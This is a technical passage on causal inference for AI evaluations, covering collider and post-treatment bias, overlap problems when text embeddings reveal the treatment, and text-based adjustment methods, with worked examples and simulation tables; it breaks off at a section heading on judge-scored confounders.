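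A collider is a variable M with two separate causes, D and U, written D → M ← U. Causes that are unrelated overall become related among units with the same value of M. For example, a model can be cautious because of safety training or because of a hidden disposition acquired in pretraining. Among equally cautious models, those without safety training will tend to have more of the hidden disposition. If the disposition also reduces harm, the models without safety training in this comparison will look safer than such models are on average.

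A variable that the treatment changes is often both part of how the treatment works and affected by other causes of the outcome. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) gives the example of a community policing programme that some places never properly implemented. Studying only the places that implemented it properly is a mistake, because implementation is part of how the programme works and also depends on local conditions that affect crime. An AI developer makes the same mistake by discarding the runs in which safety training seemed to fail before comparing the rest with models that had no safety training.

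### An example in which the sign changes

Let the units be training runs, with D = 1 if a coin toss selects the run for safety training. M is the finished model's caution, which the developer measures from its answers. U is the hidden disposition, and Y is a harm score:

M = D + U + e

Y = −0.2D − 0.5M − U + noise

U, e and the noise are independent standard normal variables. Safety training lowers harm by 0.2 directly. It also raises caution by 1, which lowers harm by another 0.5, so the total effect is −0.7. Comparing average harm in the two groups recovers this value, because the coin toss makes D independent of U and e.

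Adjusting for caution gives a different result:

1. Take the average of Y given D and M: E[Y | D, M] = −0.2D − 0.5M − E[U | D, M].
2. D and M together reveal the sum U + e = M − D, but not how it divides between U and e. Since the two have the same variance, the best guess is half each, so E[U | D, M] = (M − D)/2.
3. Substitute this into the first line: E[Y | D, M] = −0.2D − 0.5M − 0.5M + 0.5D = 0.3D − M.

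At every level of caution, models with safety training have a harm score 0.3 higher than models without it. DML therefore converges to +0.3 with either score.

The reason is easiest to see with two models that both have M = 1.

| Safety training | Caution | Expected disposition U | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The untrained model is already this cautious, so it probably has a favourable disposition. The trained model's caution comes from the training, and its disposition is 0.5 lower on average. This raises its expected harm by 0.5, which outweighs the direct benefit of 0.2.

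In linear models, post-treatment bias is the sum of a part from blocking the mediator and an unintended part from other mechanisms, according to *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025). Here, blocking the path through caution moves the estimate from −0.7 to −0.2, and the collider moves it from −0.2 to +0.3. The size of the collider part depends on how much of the variation in caution, among models with the same training, comes from the hidden disposition:

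| Share of variation due to U | Adjusted estimate | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 20% | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 50% | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The wrong estimate can also look better than the right one. With 1,000 runs, half of them with safety training, the plain comparison has a standard error of about 0.12 and a typical interval from −0.93 to −0.47. The residual-on-residual estimate that adjusts for caution has a standard error of about 0.08 and a typical interval from 0.14 to 0.46. Caution explains about 58% of the variation in harm, so choosing covariates by held-out R² would favor including it. Overlap is also good, since the propensity given caution is between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 for most runs.

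No other check on these three variables would reveal the problem. In a second world with no hidden disposition, M = D + v and Y = 0.3D − M + noise, where v has variance 2 and the noise has variance 1.5. D, M and Y have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. The total effect is −0.7 in both, but the direct effect is −0.2 in the first world and +0.3 in the second. Even with random assignment and unlimited data on these variables, a researcher could not tell whether the direct effect of safety training is helpful or harmful.

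### Response length

Answer length is a tempting covariate because longer answers have more room for almost anything, including harmful content and warnings. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports the side effects of training Qwen3.8-27B to answer in a shorter and plainer style. After training, the model volunteered fewer of the warnings that investors should receive, such as that they may lose their money. The stricter of two automated detectors found 27.6% of the expected warnings before training and 6.1% after. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

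When Han added the logarithm of length to a regression, the sign of the training effect flipped, as if the new style had increased warnings. Han discarded this result because length is a post-treatment variable. The two models' typical lengths differed almost tenfold, so extrapolation may also have contributed to the flip. When Han instructed both models to write to a given length, the trained model still gave warnings 3 to 5 percentage points less often at 400 and 800 characters, with no clear difference at 100 or 200. That makes the reversed sign hard to believe, though Han notes that no one can confirm from the stored records which model produced which of these answers.

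Sometimes the researcher wants the direct effect. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judge chooses between a tested model's answer and a baseline model's answer on each of 805 instructions, and the judge tends to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero.

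The correction made the benchmark harder to game. Before it, telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues openly treat length as a mediator, so they do not confuse the direct effect with the total effect.

But their estimate is a direct effect only if no hidden variable influences both the length of an answer and the judge's preference. A model that performs poorly on a topic may write an answer that is both short and poor, and the regression could wrongly attribute the judge's preference to length. Dubois and colleagues considered a deliberate version, in which a developer cuts off the answers to instructions that the model handles badly. To reduce this error, they penalised large length coefficients, so that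 the regression attributes poor performance to the model first.

### Refusals

Researchers often adjust for refusals without noticing, by scoring only the questions that a model answered. Han's study includes a case where this reverses the conclusion. KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark about social stereotypes, includes ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Han asked the model 8,139 of these questions before and after a stage of safety training.

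| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 1,397 | 535 |
| Answers against the stereotype | 223 | 40 |
| Stereotyped answers, share of all scored questions | 17.16% | 6.70% |
| Stereotyped answers, share of answered questions | 86.23% | 93.04% |

The trained model gives far fewer stereotyped answers, but it looks more prejudiced when it does answer. The training removed 62% of the stereotyped answers and 82% of the others, so stereotypes make up a larger share of the answers that remain. Of the 535 remaining stereotyped answers, 517 are to questions that the model also answered with a stereotype before the training.

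Using "answered or not" as a covariate in DML would give a similarly misleading result. The contrast is zero among unanswered questions, because an abstention contains no stereotype, and +6.8 points among answered ones. The model answered about 14% of the questions on average across the two stages, so the adjusted contrast is about +0.9 points, whereas the actual change was −10.5 points.

The two shares cover different sets of questions, so Han does not interpret the higher share as a change in the model's preferences. The same caution applies to Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scores for safe answers.

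### Reasoning text

Safety training can teach a model to discuss the risks of a request before answering it, and this discussion may be how the training prevents harm. If so, adjusting for the reasoning text removes part of the training's effect. The text also depends on the model's capability and on how difficult the request is for it. Both can affect the final answer, so the text can be a collider as well.

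A common form of selection in research on reasoning text is to keep only the cases in which the model's answer was correct. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what this does to estimates of faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value and checked whether the final answer changed as it should. With A = 1 if it did and C = 1 if the model had solved the original problem, restricting the data to correct answers raises the measured rate by exactly

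Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The restriction is therefore harmless only if success on the original problem is uncorrelated with the right response to the change.

| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all cases | Faithfulness, correct cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% |

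The increase ranges from 1.6 to 7.4 points, so it does not cancel out when a researcher compares two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first across all cases but third across only the correct ones, although the samples are too small to establish a ranking. A study of safety training would have the same issue if the training changed which problems the model could solve.

Pan and Pan considered two explanations. Hard problems may lower both accuracy and faithfulness, so that selecting on correctness favours easy problems. Or correctness may be a collider, because a model can get the right answer either by following its written reasoning or by using a hidden shortcut. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations that could be changed account for about 43% of the gap. The rest is unexplained, and their detector found no use of shortcuts in the main runs. The study is therefore good evidence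 that selecting on correctness changes the result, but not that a collider is the cause.

### How much damage can a few covariates do?

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, simulated data with 1,000 observations, 100 covariates and a true direct effect of 1. In the main simulations only 10 covariates mattered, and the causal diagram determined how they related to treatment and outcome. They used double selection, a predecessor of DML that is also insensitive to small errors. Lasso picks the covariates that predict the outcome, then those that predict the treatment, and an ordinary regression adjusts for both sets.

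They repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The table shows the average bias for different numbers of relevant covariates.

| Role of the relevant covariates | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common causes of treatment and outcome | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| M-graph | −0.054 | −0.120 | −0.134 |
| Mediators | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Mediators that share hidden causes with the outcome | −0.134 | −0.534 | −0.728 |

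In an M-graph, the covariate affects neither treatment nor outcome, but it is a collider because it shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome. The bias for both kinds of mediator is measured against the direct effect, so the near-zero values for simple mediators do not mean that the method found the total effect. In the invented example, caution is a mediator that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, which is the case with the largest bias. Even one such covariate among 100 moved the estimate by 13%.

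Double selection usually beats running lasso on the outcome alone, because it also finds confounders that are strongly related to the treatment but only weakly to the outcome. In the M-graph this advantage disappeared, with a bias of −0.120 against −0.119. Outcome-only lasso most often picked 5 of the 10 harmful covariates, while double selection most often picked all 10. A search for variables related to the treatment will readily find those that the treatment changed. Hünermund and colleagues report very similar patterns with boosting in place of lasso. Cross-fitting would not help, because it addresses overfitting and this bias comes from which covariates enter the analysis.

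They also reanalysed Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn's well-known study of the gender wage gap in the United States, using six waves of survey data from 1981 to 2011. The original study left out marital status because women's decisions about work may influence it. When Hünermund and colleagues made marital status available to the method, it was selected in every wave. The resulting estimates of the wage gap were on average 10.6% larger than those from an ordinary regression without marital status. When the method also excluded marital status, its estimates were close to the regression's.

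This application is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true gap. It shows that one questionable covariate can change the estimate, but calling that change a bias assumes that hidden factors influence both marriage and wages.

### Is this a fault of the method?

The simulations by Hünermund and colleagues do not refute the theory behind DML, because they violate its assumptions. The method always presupposed valid covariates. Ahrens and colleagues state that using DML requires sound identifying assumptions, and Chernozhukov and colleagues warn in their textbook that adjusting for post-treatment variables is almost always a bad idea. Fuhr and colleagues conclude from their evaluation that DML does not automatically correct for badly chosen covariates.

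But researchers who give this reply can no longer appeal to one of the most attractive reasons for using DML, which is that adjusting for hundreds of covariates makes unconfoundedness more believable. Hünermund and colleagues call this argument circular because the method already needs unconfounded covariates. They conclude that a researcher must justify each covariate individually and that a small, well-understood set may be better than a large one.

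That demand seems too strong when all the covariates describe a single object. Nobody can give a separate causal argument for each of the 768 numbers in a text representation, but one argument may cover them all. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that adjusting for all the direct causes of the treatment is valid, and remains valid after adding variables that the treatment does not affect. If a router chooses a model from the prompt alone, the full prompt is therefore a valid covariate, however many numbers represent it. The model's answer, also taken as a whole, does not meet this condition because the choice of model affects it.

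A developer can also know more about post-treatment covariates than about ordinary unmeasured confounding. In an AI evaluation, the developer often knows that training changed answer length or the refusal rate, because it was meant to, so assuming unconfoundedness is harder to excuse.

Dropping every covariate that the treatment can change works when the treatment is randomized, but it can fail in observational data. Caetano and colleagues define a bad control as a covariate that the treatment affects and that also helps predict how outcomes would have changed without the treatment. Their example is the effect of losing a job on later earnings. Earnings follow different trends in different occupations, so the analysis needs to adjust for occupation, but losing a job can also push someone into another occupation. Including the new occupation biases the estimate, and leaving occupation out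 assumes that no adjustment for it was needed. Under extra assumptions about what the workers' occupations would have been had they kept their jobs, Caetano and colleagues estimated an effect on earnings about 30% smaller than either of these approaches gave.

The same dilemma could arise with safety training. Suppose developers give the most safety training to the models that were initially most willing to help with harmful requests. Initial willingness is then a confounder. If the only surviving record of it is each finished model's refusal rate, that rate reflects both the initial willingness and the effect of the training. In general, neither adjusting for the refusal rate nor ignoring it gives the total effect of the training.

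### Why timing alone does not settle the matter

Adjusting only for variables fixed before the treatment avoids most of these problems, but such variables can still cause bias, as in the M-graph. Suppose outside experts audited some base models before safety training began. Cautious developers were more likely to request an audit, and they later used more safety training. Models with a lot of hazardous knowledge were also more likely to be audited, and they produced more harm. Suppose also that developers' caution is unrelated to their models' hazardous knowledge, and that the audit itself changed nothing.

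An unadjusted comparison is then unbiased. Among audited models, however, those from less cautious developers were probably audited because they had hazardous knowledge. Less safety training is therefore associated with more harm among audited models for a reason unrelated to the training, and adjusting for the audit makes safety training look more effective than it is.

Statisticians disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. According to the textbook by Chernozhukov and colleagues, some argue that it is usually smaller than the bias from leaving out a confounder, so researchers should adjust when in doubt. Others prefer to decide case by case. If the audit also led developers to change their safety training, it would be both a confounder and a collider, and the estimate would be biased whether or not researchers adjusted for it.

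Adjusting for a variable that influences only the treatment can also make existing confounding bias worse. Suppose the amount of safety training is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: the safety team's budget, the developer's unrecorded caution, and chance. Each unit of caution also lowers harm by 1 through other channels. Without adjustment, caution accounts for a third of the variation in safety training, and the bias is −1/3. Adjusting for the budget removes variation unrelated to caution, so caution accounts for half of what is left and the bias grows to −1/2. For this reason, Chernozhukov and colleagues advise against adjusting for variables known to affect the outcome only through the treatment.

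Some variables that come after the treatment are safe to adjust for. If a developer picks the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) by lottery after training, the training cannot influence it. Adjusting for the temperature then causes no bias and may make the estimate more precise.

Adjusting for a variable that the training changes need not bias the estimate if the variable has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose safety training makes a model open some of its answers with a particular greeting that neither affects harm nor shares a hidden cause with it. Adjusting for the greeting leaves the estimate unbiased but less precise, because it removes some of the variation in treatment. If the greeting appeared in every answer from the trained model and in no others, it would predict the treatment perfectly and there would be no overlap.

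## What happens when the covariates reveal which model was used?

A greeting that appears only in the safety-trained model's answers would identify the model. Even without such a feature, a learner can often predict which model wrote an answer, because two models' answers differ slightly in many ways, such as length, formatting and word choice. A representation of the whole answer captures most of these differences. If a researcher includes it among the covariates, the propensities move towards 0 or 1 and the treatment residuals towards zero, leaving little variation in treatment for estimating the effect.

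Suppose two models each wrote half of the answers in a dataset, and each of 100 unrelated style features appears in 60% of model A's answers and 40% of model B's. One feature explains only 4% of the variation in which model wrote an answer. A learner that counts all 100 identifies the right model for about 98% of answers and explains about 93% of the variation. Real style features are related to each other, so each one adds less, but a representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers in which to record them. Even the pattern of requests that a model refuses can identify the training run that produced the model.

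Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, derive a limit on how much overlap can remain. Take the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach when it predicts the treatment from the representation. For any margin α below one half,

share of units with a propensity between α and 1 − α ≤ lowest error rate / α

This holds because even the best classifier is wrong with probability at least α on every unit in that range. In the example, the error rate is about 2.2%, so at most 22% of answers can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and the actual share is about 6%. Researchers can apply the limit without knowing the best classifier. If a classifier is wrong on only 1% of a large held-out sample, at most about 10% of units have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

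### The cost in variance and bias

In the partially linear model, with correct nuisance functions and a constant error variance σ², the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

Var(θ̂) = σ² / (n E[V²])

where V is the treatment residual D − r₀(X). A treatment split evenly between the units has a variance of 0.25. If the covariates explain a share R² of it, then E[V²] = 0.25(1 − R²). The variance of the estimate is therefore 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if the covariates did not predict the treatment at all.

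The table below assumes 10,000 answers, σ² = 0.25 and a true effect of zero. The last column shows the bias if the fitted functions for treatment and outcome are both off by 0.03, always in the same direction as each other.

| R² for treatment | Variance multiplied by | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.26 |

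With an R² of 0.99, the 10,000 answers give no more precision than 100 answers would if the treatment were unpredictable.

The bias grows too, because its denominator is also the mean squared treatment residual, E[V²]. It grows roughly in proportion to 1/E[V²], while the standard error grows only with the square root of that. The confidence interval therefore becomes less likely to contain the true effect even as it gets wider, and in the last row the bias is more than two and a half standard errors. A learner may well predict an obvious treatment more accurately than a subtle one, which would reduce the bias. But to keep the bias at 0.004 in the last row, the product of the two errors would have to fall to about a hundredth of its size.

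The AIPW score has the same problem. With a constant error variance and correct nuisance functions, its variance is σ²/n times the average of 1/[r(1 − r)], where r is the propensity. If all units are equally easy to recognise, this variance grows by the same factors as in the table. If some are much easier to recognise than others, the AIPW score has a higher variance than the residual score, because a few units with propensities near 0 or 1 can dominate the average.

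Some of this problem is unavoidable, since confounders predict the treatment by definition and the researcher has to adjust for them. The avoidable part comes from features that reveal the treatment but are unrelated to the outcome. A good representation would keep the confounders and drop those features, and researchers have tried several ways of building one.

### Compressing the text into two predicted outcomes

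The problem is most severe when the treatment is a property of the text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how an email's politeness affects the time until a reply. The full text shows whether the email is polite, so the propensity for politeness given that text is 0 or 1. They call this overlap violation apparent because the words that indicate politeness may not be the ones that cause confounding.

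They imagine the text as three parts: one that depends only on the treatment, one that depends only on other traits such as the topic, and one that depends on both. Adjustment requires only the last two. They aim to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the average effect of switching the treatment in treated texts while keeping those two parts fixed.

No one knows which words belong to which part, so the method works through the outcome regression instead. If two emails have the same predicted outcome when polite and the same predicted outcome when rude, they are interchangeable for the purposes of adjustment. These two predictions can therefore replace the whole text:

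1. Fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the outcome with and without the treatment, using cross-fitting.
2. Estimate the propensity from the two predicted outcomes alone.
3. Put the predictions and the propensity into the orthogonal score for the average effect on the treated.

A propensity with only two inputs is easy to estimate. The error of the outcome regression then has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). It would have to shrink faster than n^(−1/2) if the estimator simply averaged the predicted effects.

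Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes. The treatment was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. Across eight settings, their estimator's 95% intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of simulations, compared with 0% to 2% for the estimator that only averages predictions. Their estimator also had smaller bias in seven of the eight settings. Its coverage was still well below 95%, which Gui and Veitch think may be due to inaccurate outcome predictions.

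The method also relies on extrapolation. The data contain no rude email with the same words as a polite one, so the model has to use other emails to estimate what the polite email's outcome would have been if it were rude. That estimate is valid only if the outcome depends on the text in the way the three-part division assumes.

Neubrander and colleagues later applied the method to Amazon reviews of health products, where the treatment was using positive rather than negative sentiment words. Only 2% to 6% of the estimated propensities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. With a continuous outcome and weak confounding, the method reduced the bias from 0.61 to 0.14, even though the propensities needed capping. With a yes-or-no outcome, it did not reduce the bias, which was 0.17 compared with 0.15 without adjustment.

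One likely cause is that Gui and Veitch also train DistilBERT to predict the treatment, so that it keeps the confounders. This encourages the representation to encode the treatment itself. If the representation predicts the treatment as accurately as the full text does, it will give the same propensities of 0 and 1.

### Choosing texts instead of adjusting for them

In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) argue that adjusting for a language model's representation can cause poor overlap, and therefore bias, when the representation encodes the treatment. They instead construct or select texts in which the treatment is unrelated to the other features that matter, according to a follow-up that Neubrander and Volfovsky wrote with Tierney. Researchers can then compare readers' reactions without learning a representation. The follow-up reports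 that the earlier work found readers engage more with less intellectually humble writing. However, suitable texts are hard to produce, and the approach rules out most existing documents.

Tierney and colleagues also distinguish the effect of a kind of document from the effect of a single property. Polite emails may be longer than rude ones, for example. Showing people randomly chosen polite and rude emails measures the combined effect of politeness and length, and needs no adjustment for the text. Isolating the effect of politeness requires holding length fixed.

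A developer comparing two models usually wants the combined effect of all the differences between their answers. If the developer adjusts for the prompt but not the answer, the overlap problem in this section does not arise.

### When a known model wrote the text

A developer may still want to know the effect of a particular property of an answer, such as whether a safety warning changes what readers do. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, show how to estimate such an effect when an open language model wrote the texts. They use the internal representation from which the model produced the text, rather than learning one from data. In their experiments with Llama 3, this representation is a vector of 4,096 numbers from the last layer at the last token.

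Their running example is whether a military background in a politician's biography changes how voters rate the politician. The method makes six assumptions:

- **Consistency.** A reader's observed rating is the potential outcome for the biography that the reader saw.
- **Random prompts.** The researcher assigns prompts to readers at random, and the model writes a biography from each prompt.
- **A treatment fixed by the text.** The text alone determines whether the biography mentions a military background.
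- **Confounding features fixed by the text.** The text also determines the other features that affect ratings, and these have far fewer dimensions than the text.
- **Separability.** Ratings depend on the text only through the treatment and the confounding features, and someone could change the treatment without changing those features.
- **Deterministic decoding.** The same internal representation always produces the same text, which usually means setting the sampling temperature to zero.

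Together, these assumptions imply that the internal representation, R, determines the treatment exactly. Adjusting for R directly would therefore leave no overlap. Imai and Nakamura instead learn a deconfounder f(R), a shorter vector that predicts the outcome as well as R does once the treatment is known:

E[Y | D, f(R)] = E[Y | D, R]

They estimate the effect as follows:

1. Train a neural network to compress R into f(R) and predict the outcome from f(R), with separate outputs for treated and untreated texts. The training minimises the average of (Y − g(D, f(R)))², where g is the outcome regression.
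2. On separate data, estimate the propensity from f(R).
3. Insert both functions into the AIPW score, with cross-fitting.

The important difference from Gui and Veitch's method is that the network in step 1 is not trained to predict the treatment. Because the network already has a separate output for each treatment value, encoding the treatment in f(R) as well would add nothing. It could still do so, however, so researchers still need to inspect the propensities.

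The simulations used 4,000 biographies of fictional politicians written by Llama 3. The treatment was the presence of a word such as "military" or "veteran". The hidden confounders were the text's sentiment and a topic combining politics and education. In a second version, the treatment and confounder were two topics that shared many words, which probably violates separability. The true effect was between 10 and 20 in every setting. The table gives the bias over 200 simulations, with the coverage of 95% intervals in brackets.

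| Separability | Confounding | No adjustment | Gui and Veitch | Imai and Nakamura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Weak | 3.6 (0%) | 0.6 (93%) | −0.3 (94%) |
| Holds | Moderate | 8.0 (0%) | 2.1 (92%) | −1.1 (95%) |
| Holds | Strong | 86 (0%) | 208 (26%) | −15 (88%) |
| Probably fails | Weak | 2.2 (3%) | 6.2 (5%) | 3.2 (0%) |
| Probably fails | Moderate | 4.4 (0%) | 12 (6%) | 6.7 (0%) |
| Probably fails | Strong | 44 (0%) | 207 (26%) | 76 (0%) |

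With separability and moderate confounding, the new method was much more stable, with a typical error of 2.7 compared with 18.3 for Gui and Veitch's method. Under strong confounding, it was far better than the alternatives but not very useful, because its bias was about as large as the effect and its intervals were 113 wide on average. When separability probably failed, it did worse than making no adjustment.

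The propensities were at least a warning sign in those cases, because they were close to zero for many untreated texts. With Gui and Veitch's method, extreme propensities also appeared when separability held, so they are less useful as a diagnostic. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking separability more directly by having a person or a model change only the treatment in each text and then collecting new ratings. If separability holds, the estimate from the edited texts should be close to the original one.

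The method can also use texts the model did not write, by having the model repeat them word for word. Imai and Nakamura did this with Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates and 5,291 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Gui and Veitch's method gave 45.7 points, and all of its propensities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. The true effect is unknown, but 4.9 points is much more plausible than 45.7 on this scale.

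This approach suits questions about one feature of an answer, such as a warning, but not the effect of safety training, which changes many features at once and so violates separability. The internal representations of two different models are also not directly comparable. A researcher could have one model repeat both models' answers to put the representations in a common format, but separability would still fail.

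### Removing the treatment from the representation

Another idea is to remove information about the treatment from a general-purpose representation. This risks removing information about confounders, which also contain information about the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated documents made of 20 topics. Two topics contained only the words that defined a document as treated or untreated, and the other 18 supplied the confounding. The true effect was 0.5. The table shows AIPW estimates over 1,000 simulations, alongside the plain comparison of means.

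| Covariates | Bias | Variance | Propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison of means) | 0.110 | 0.0026 | – |
| All topics | 0.020 | 0.0066 | 99.98% |
| Topics fitted after deleting treatment words | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 1.7% |
| All topics, with treatment signal erased | 0.110 | 0.0026 | 0.02% |

The last row used LEACE, which removes from a representation everything that linearly predicts the treatment. Overlap became nearly perfect, but the estimate was the same as with no adjustment because LEACE also removed the confounding information. A researcher who looked only at the propensities would have preferred this version.

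Deleting the words that define the treatment worked better. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if the remaining text is unrelated to the treatment once the true confounders are known, the propensities stay within the range that those confounders allow. For the Amazon reviews of health products, they trained a language model with the sentiment words hidden and penalised extreme propensities. With a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, the bias fell to 0.03, and 96% of propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9.

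Masking requires a list of the words that define the treatment. Such a list exists for sentiment, but probably not for "written by model A", since that information is spread across the whole answer.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, remove the treatment without a word list. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to generate versions of a text with more or less of a chosen feature. The treatment is whether a text scores in the top or bottom fifth on that feature. Changing one feature tends to change others, so the researchers need to adjust for the rest of the text, but the raw embedding predicts the treatment almost perfectly.

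Their main solution is to residualise the embedding. They predict each of its numbers from the treatment, subtract the prediction, and use what remains as covariates in a version of the residual-on-residual score that allows the effect to vary. A simpler version drops the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Dropping it works best when the feature responds well to steering, because the treatment information is then concentrated in that component.

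Feldman and colleagues show that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features of the text still differ between treated and untreated texts with the same residualised embedding, and L measures how strongly the outcome can respond to those features. If L = 3 and δ = 0.1, the bias is at most 0.6. Removing more of the embedding improves overlap but can raise δ and therefore the bound. Researchers cannot compute the bound in practice because no one measures the other features separately.

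In simulations with a true effect of 5, residualising greatly reduced the bias and the typical error compared with using the raw embedding. But the simulated outcomes depended on the text only through the treatment and the residualised embedding, so the simulations did not include the case in which residualising removes a confounder.

In the earlier router example, the large model received 80% of the hard prompts and looked 0.06 worse than the small model, although it was really 0.15 better. For a yes-or-no treatment, residualising means subtracting each group's average from its covariates. Both models' prompts then have the same average difficulty, so a linear regression makes no correction for difficulty and returns the raw difference of −0.06. A flexible learner might recover some of the lost information from other features of the distribution, but it could also recover the treatment from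 them.

### Building overlap into the question

Wibisono and Wang avoid extreme weights by estimating the effect of a smaller change. Their running example is how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. They score how strongly each description displays a feature, such as formality, on a scale from ε to 1 − ε. The score could be the share of readers who would call the description formal. They then compare two reweightings of the existing descriptions, one that favours formal descriptions and one that favours informal ones. They make this comparison among descriptions with the same content, other writing properties and course context.

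With f for a description's score and π for the average score among comparable descriptions, the weights are

- favouring the feature: f/π
- favouring its absence: (1 − f)/(1 − π)

Since f and π both stay between ε and 1 − ε, no weight can exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε = 0.1.

Suppose half of a set of comparable descriptions have a formality score of 0.8 and an average enrolment of 60, and the other half have a score of 0.4 and an average enrolment of 40. The average score is 0.6. Favouring formality gives the more formal descriptions two thirds of the weight, for an average enrolment of 53.3. Favouring informality gives them a quarter, for an average of 45. The estimated effect of 8.3 students is correct for this change in weighting, and the difference of 20 students is correct for a comparison between the two kinds of description.

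This method cannot measure the effect of formality when comparable descriptions all have the same score. Every weight is then 1, the two averages are identical and the estimated effect is zero, whatever the true effect is. Ordinary DML would have given a huge standard error. A reader could mistake the zero for evidence that formality has no effect, so it is important to report how much the scores vary among comparable texts.

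Wibisono and Wang mainly aim to find the feature with the largest effect. To do this, they propose holding a single summary of the content fixed. If formality varies with length among texts with the same content, the reweighting changes both, and they call the result a bundled policy. In model comparisons, features such as formality or the presence of warnings would probably be bundled with many others, because training tends to change them together.

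### What trimming and compression do to the target

A researcher who finds units with extreme propensities can drop them (trimming), limit their propensities to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9 (capping), or give more weight to units whose treatment is hard to predict (overlap weighting). Trimming and overlap weighting change which average effect the study estimates.

Suppose the treatment is a safety warning in an answer and the outcome is whether the reader goes ahead with a risky plan. For 90% of answers, the rest of the text predicts almost perfectly whether there is a warning, with a propensity of 0.99 for half of them and 0.01 for the other half. In these answers, the warning lowers the probability that the reader goes ahead by 10 percentage points. For the other 10% of answers, the propensity is 0.5 and the warning lowers that probability by 2 points.

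| Method | Weight on each answer | Effect in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | Equal | −9.2 points |
| Overlap weighting | r(1 − r) | −4.1 points |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | Equal for ambiguous answers, zero for others | −2.0 points |

All three results are valid averages, but the trimmed one describes the least typical tenth of the answers. When the effect varies, the residual-on-residual score automatically applies overlap weights, so a researcher can get −4.1 without having chosen to estimate that average.

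Capping keeps the original target but weakens the correction in the AIPW score, which leaves more of the outcome regression's error in the estimate.

When the covariates predict the treatment well, a related estimand can also shrink toward zero. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) studies how much of a gap between two groups, such as men's and women's wages, remains unexplained by their characteristics. One standard definition compares each person with a mixture of the two groups' potential outcomes, weighted by the propensity. This avoids both extreme weights and extrapolation. However, if the gap is the same for everyone, the unexplained part equals that gap multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is again the share of variation in the treatment, here group membership, that the covariates explain. With an R² of 0.9, a gap of 10 points would appear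 as 1 point. Flachaire and Picard therefore warn against controlling for variables that predict the group but are irrelevant to the outcome.

Compressing the representation does not require dropping any units, but if it discards a confounder, the estimate is biased even when the propensities look good. With Gui and Veitch's method, the target also excludes any effect that works through parts of the text that the treatment and other traits jointly shape.

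Compression based on predicting the outcome also doesn't remove post-treatment bias, because a variable on the path from treatment to outcome usually predicts the outcome well. In the earlier example where safety training made models more cautious, the expected harm given training D and caution M was 0.3D − M. The two predicted outcomes are −M without training and 0.3 − M with it. Either one determines M exactly, so adjusting for them is the same as adjusting for caution. The estimate still converges to +0.3, while the total effect of the training is −0.7.

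## What if another model measures the covariates or the outcome?

Many variables in an AI evaluation come from a judge model, which a developer may use to rate how risky a prompt is or to label whether an answer is harmful or a refusal. These measurements contain errors, and an orthogonal score does not correct them. It only reduces the effect of errors in the nuisance functions, so errors in the covariates or outcomes can still lead to the wrong causal estimate, even if the nuisance functions are perfect.

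### A confounder scored by a judge

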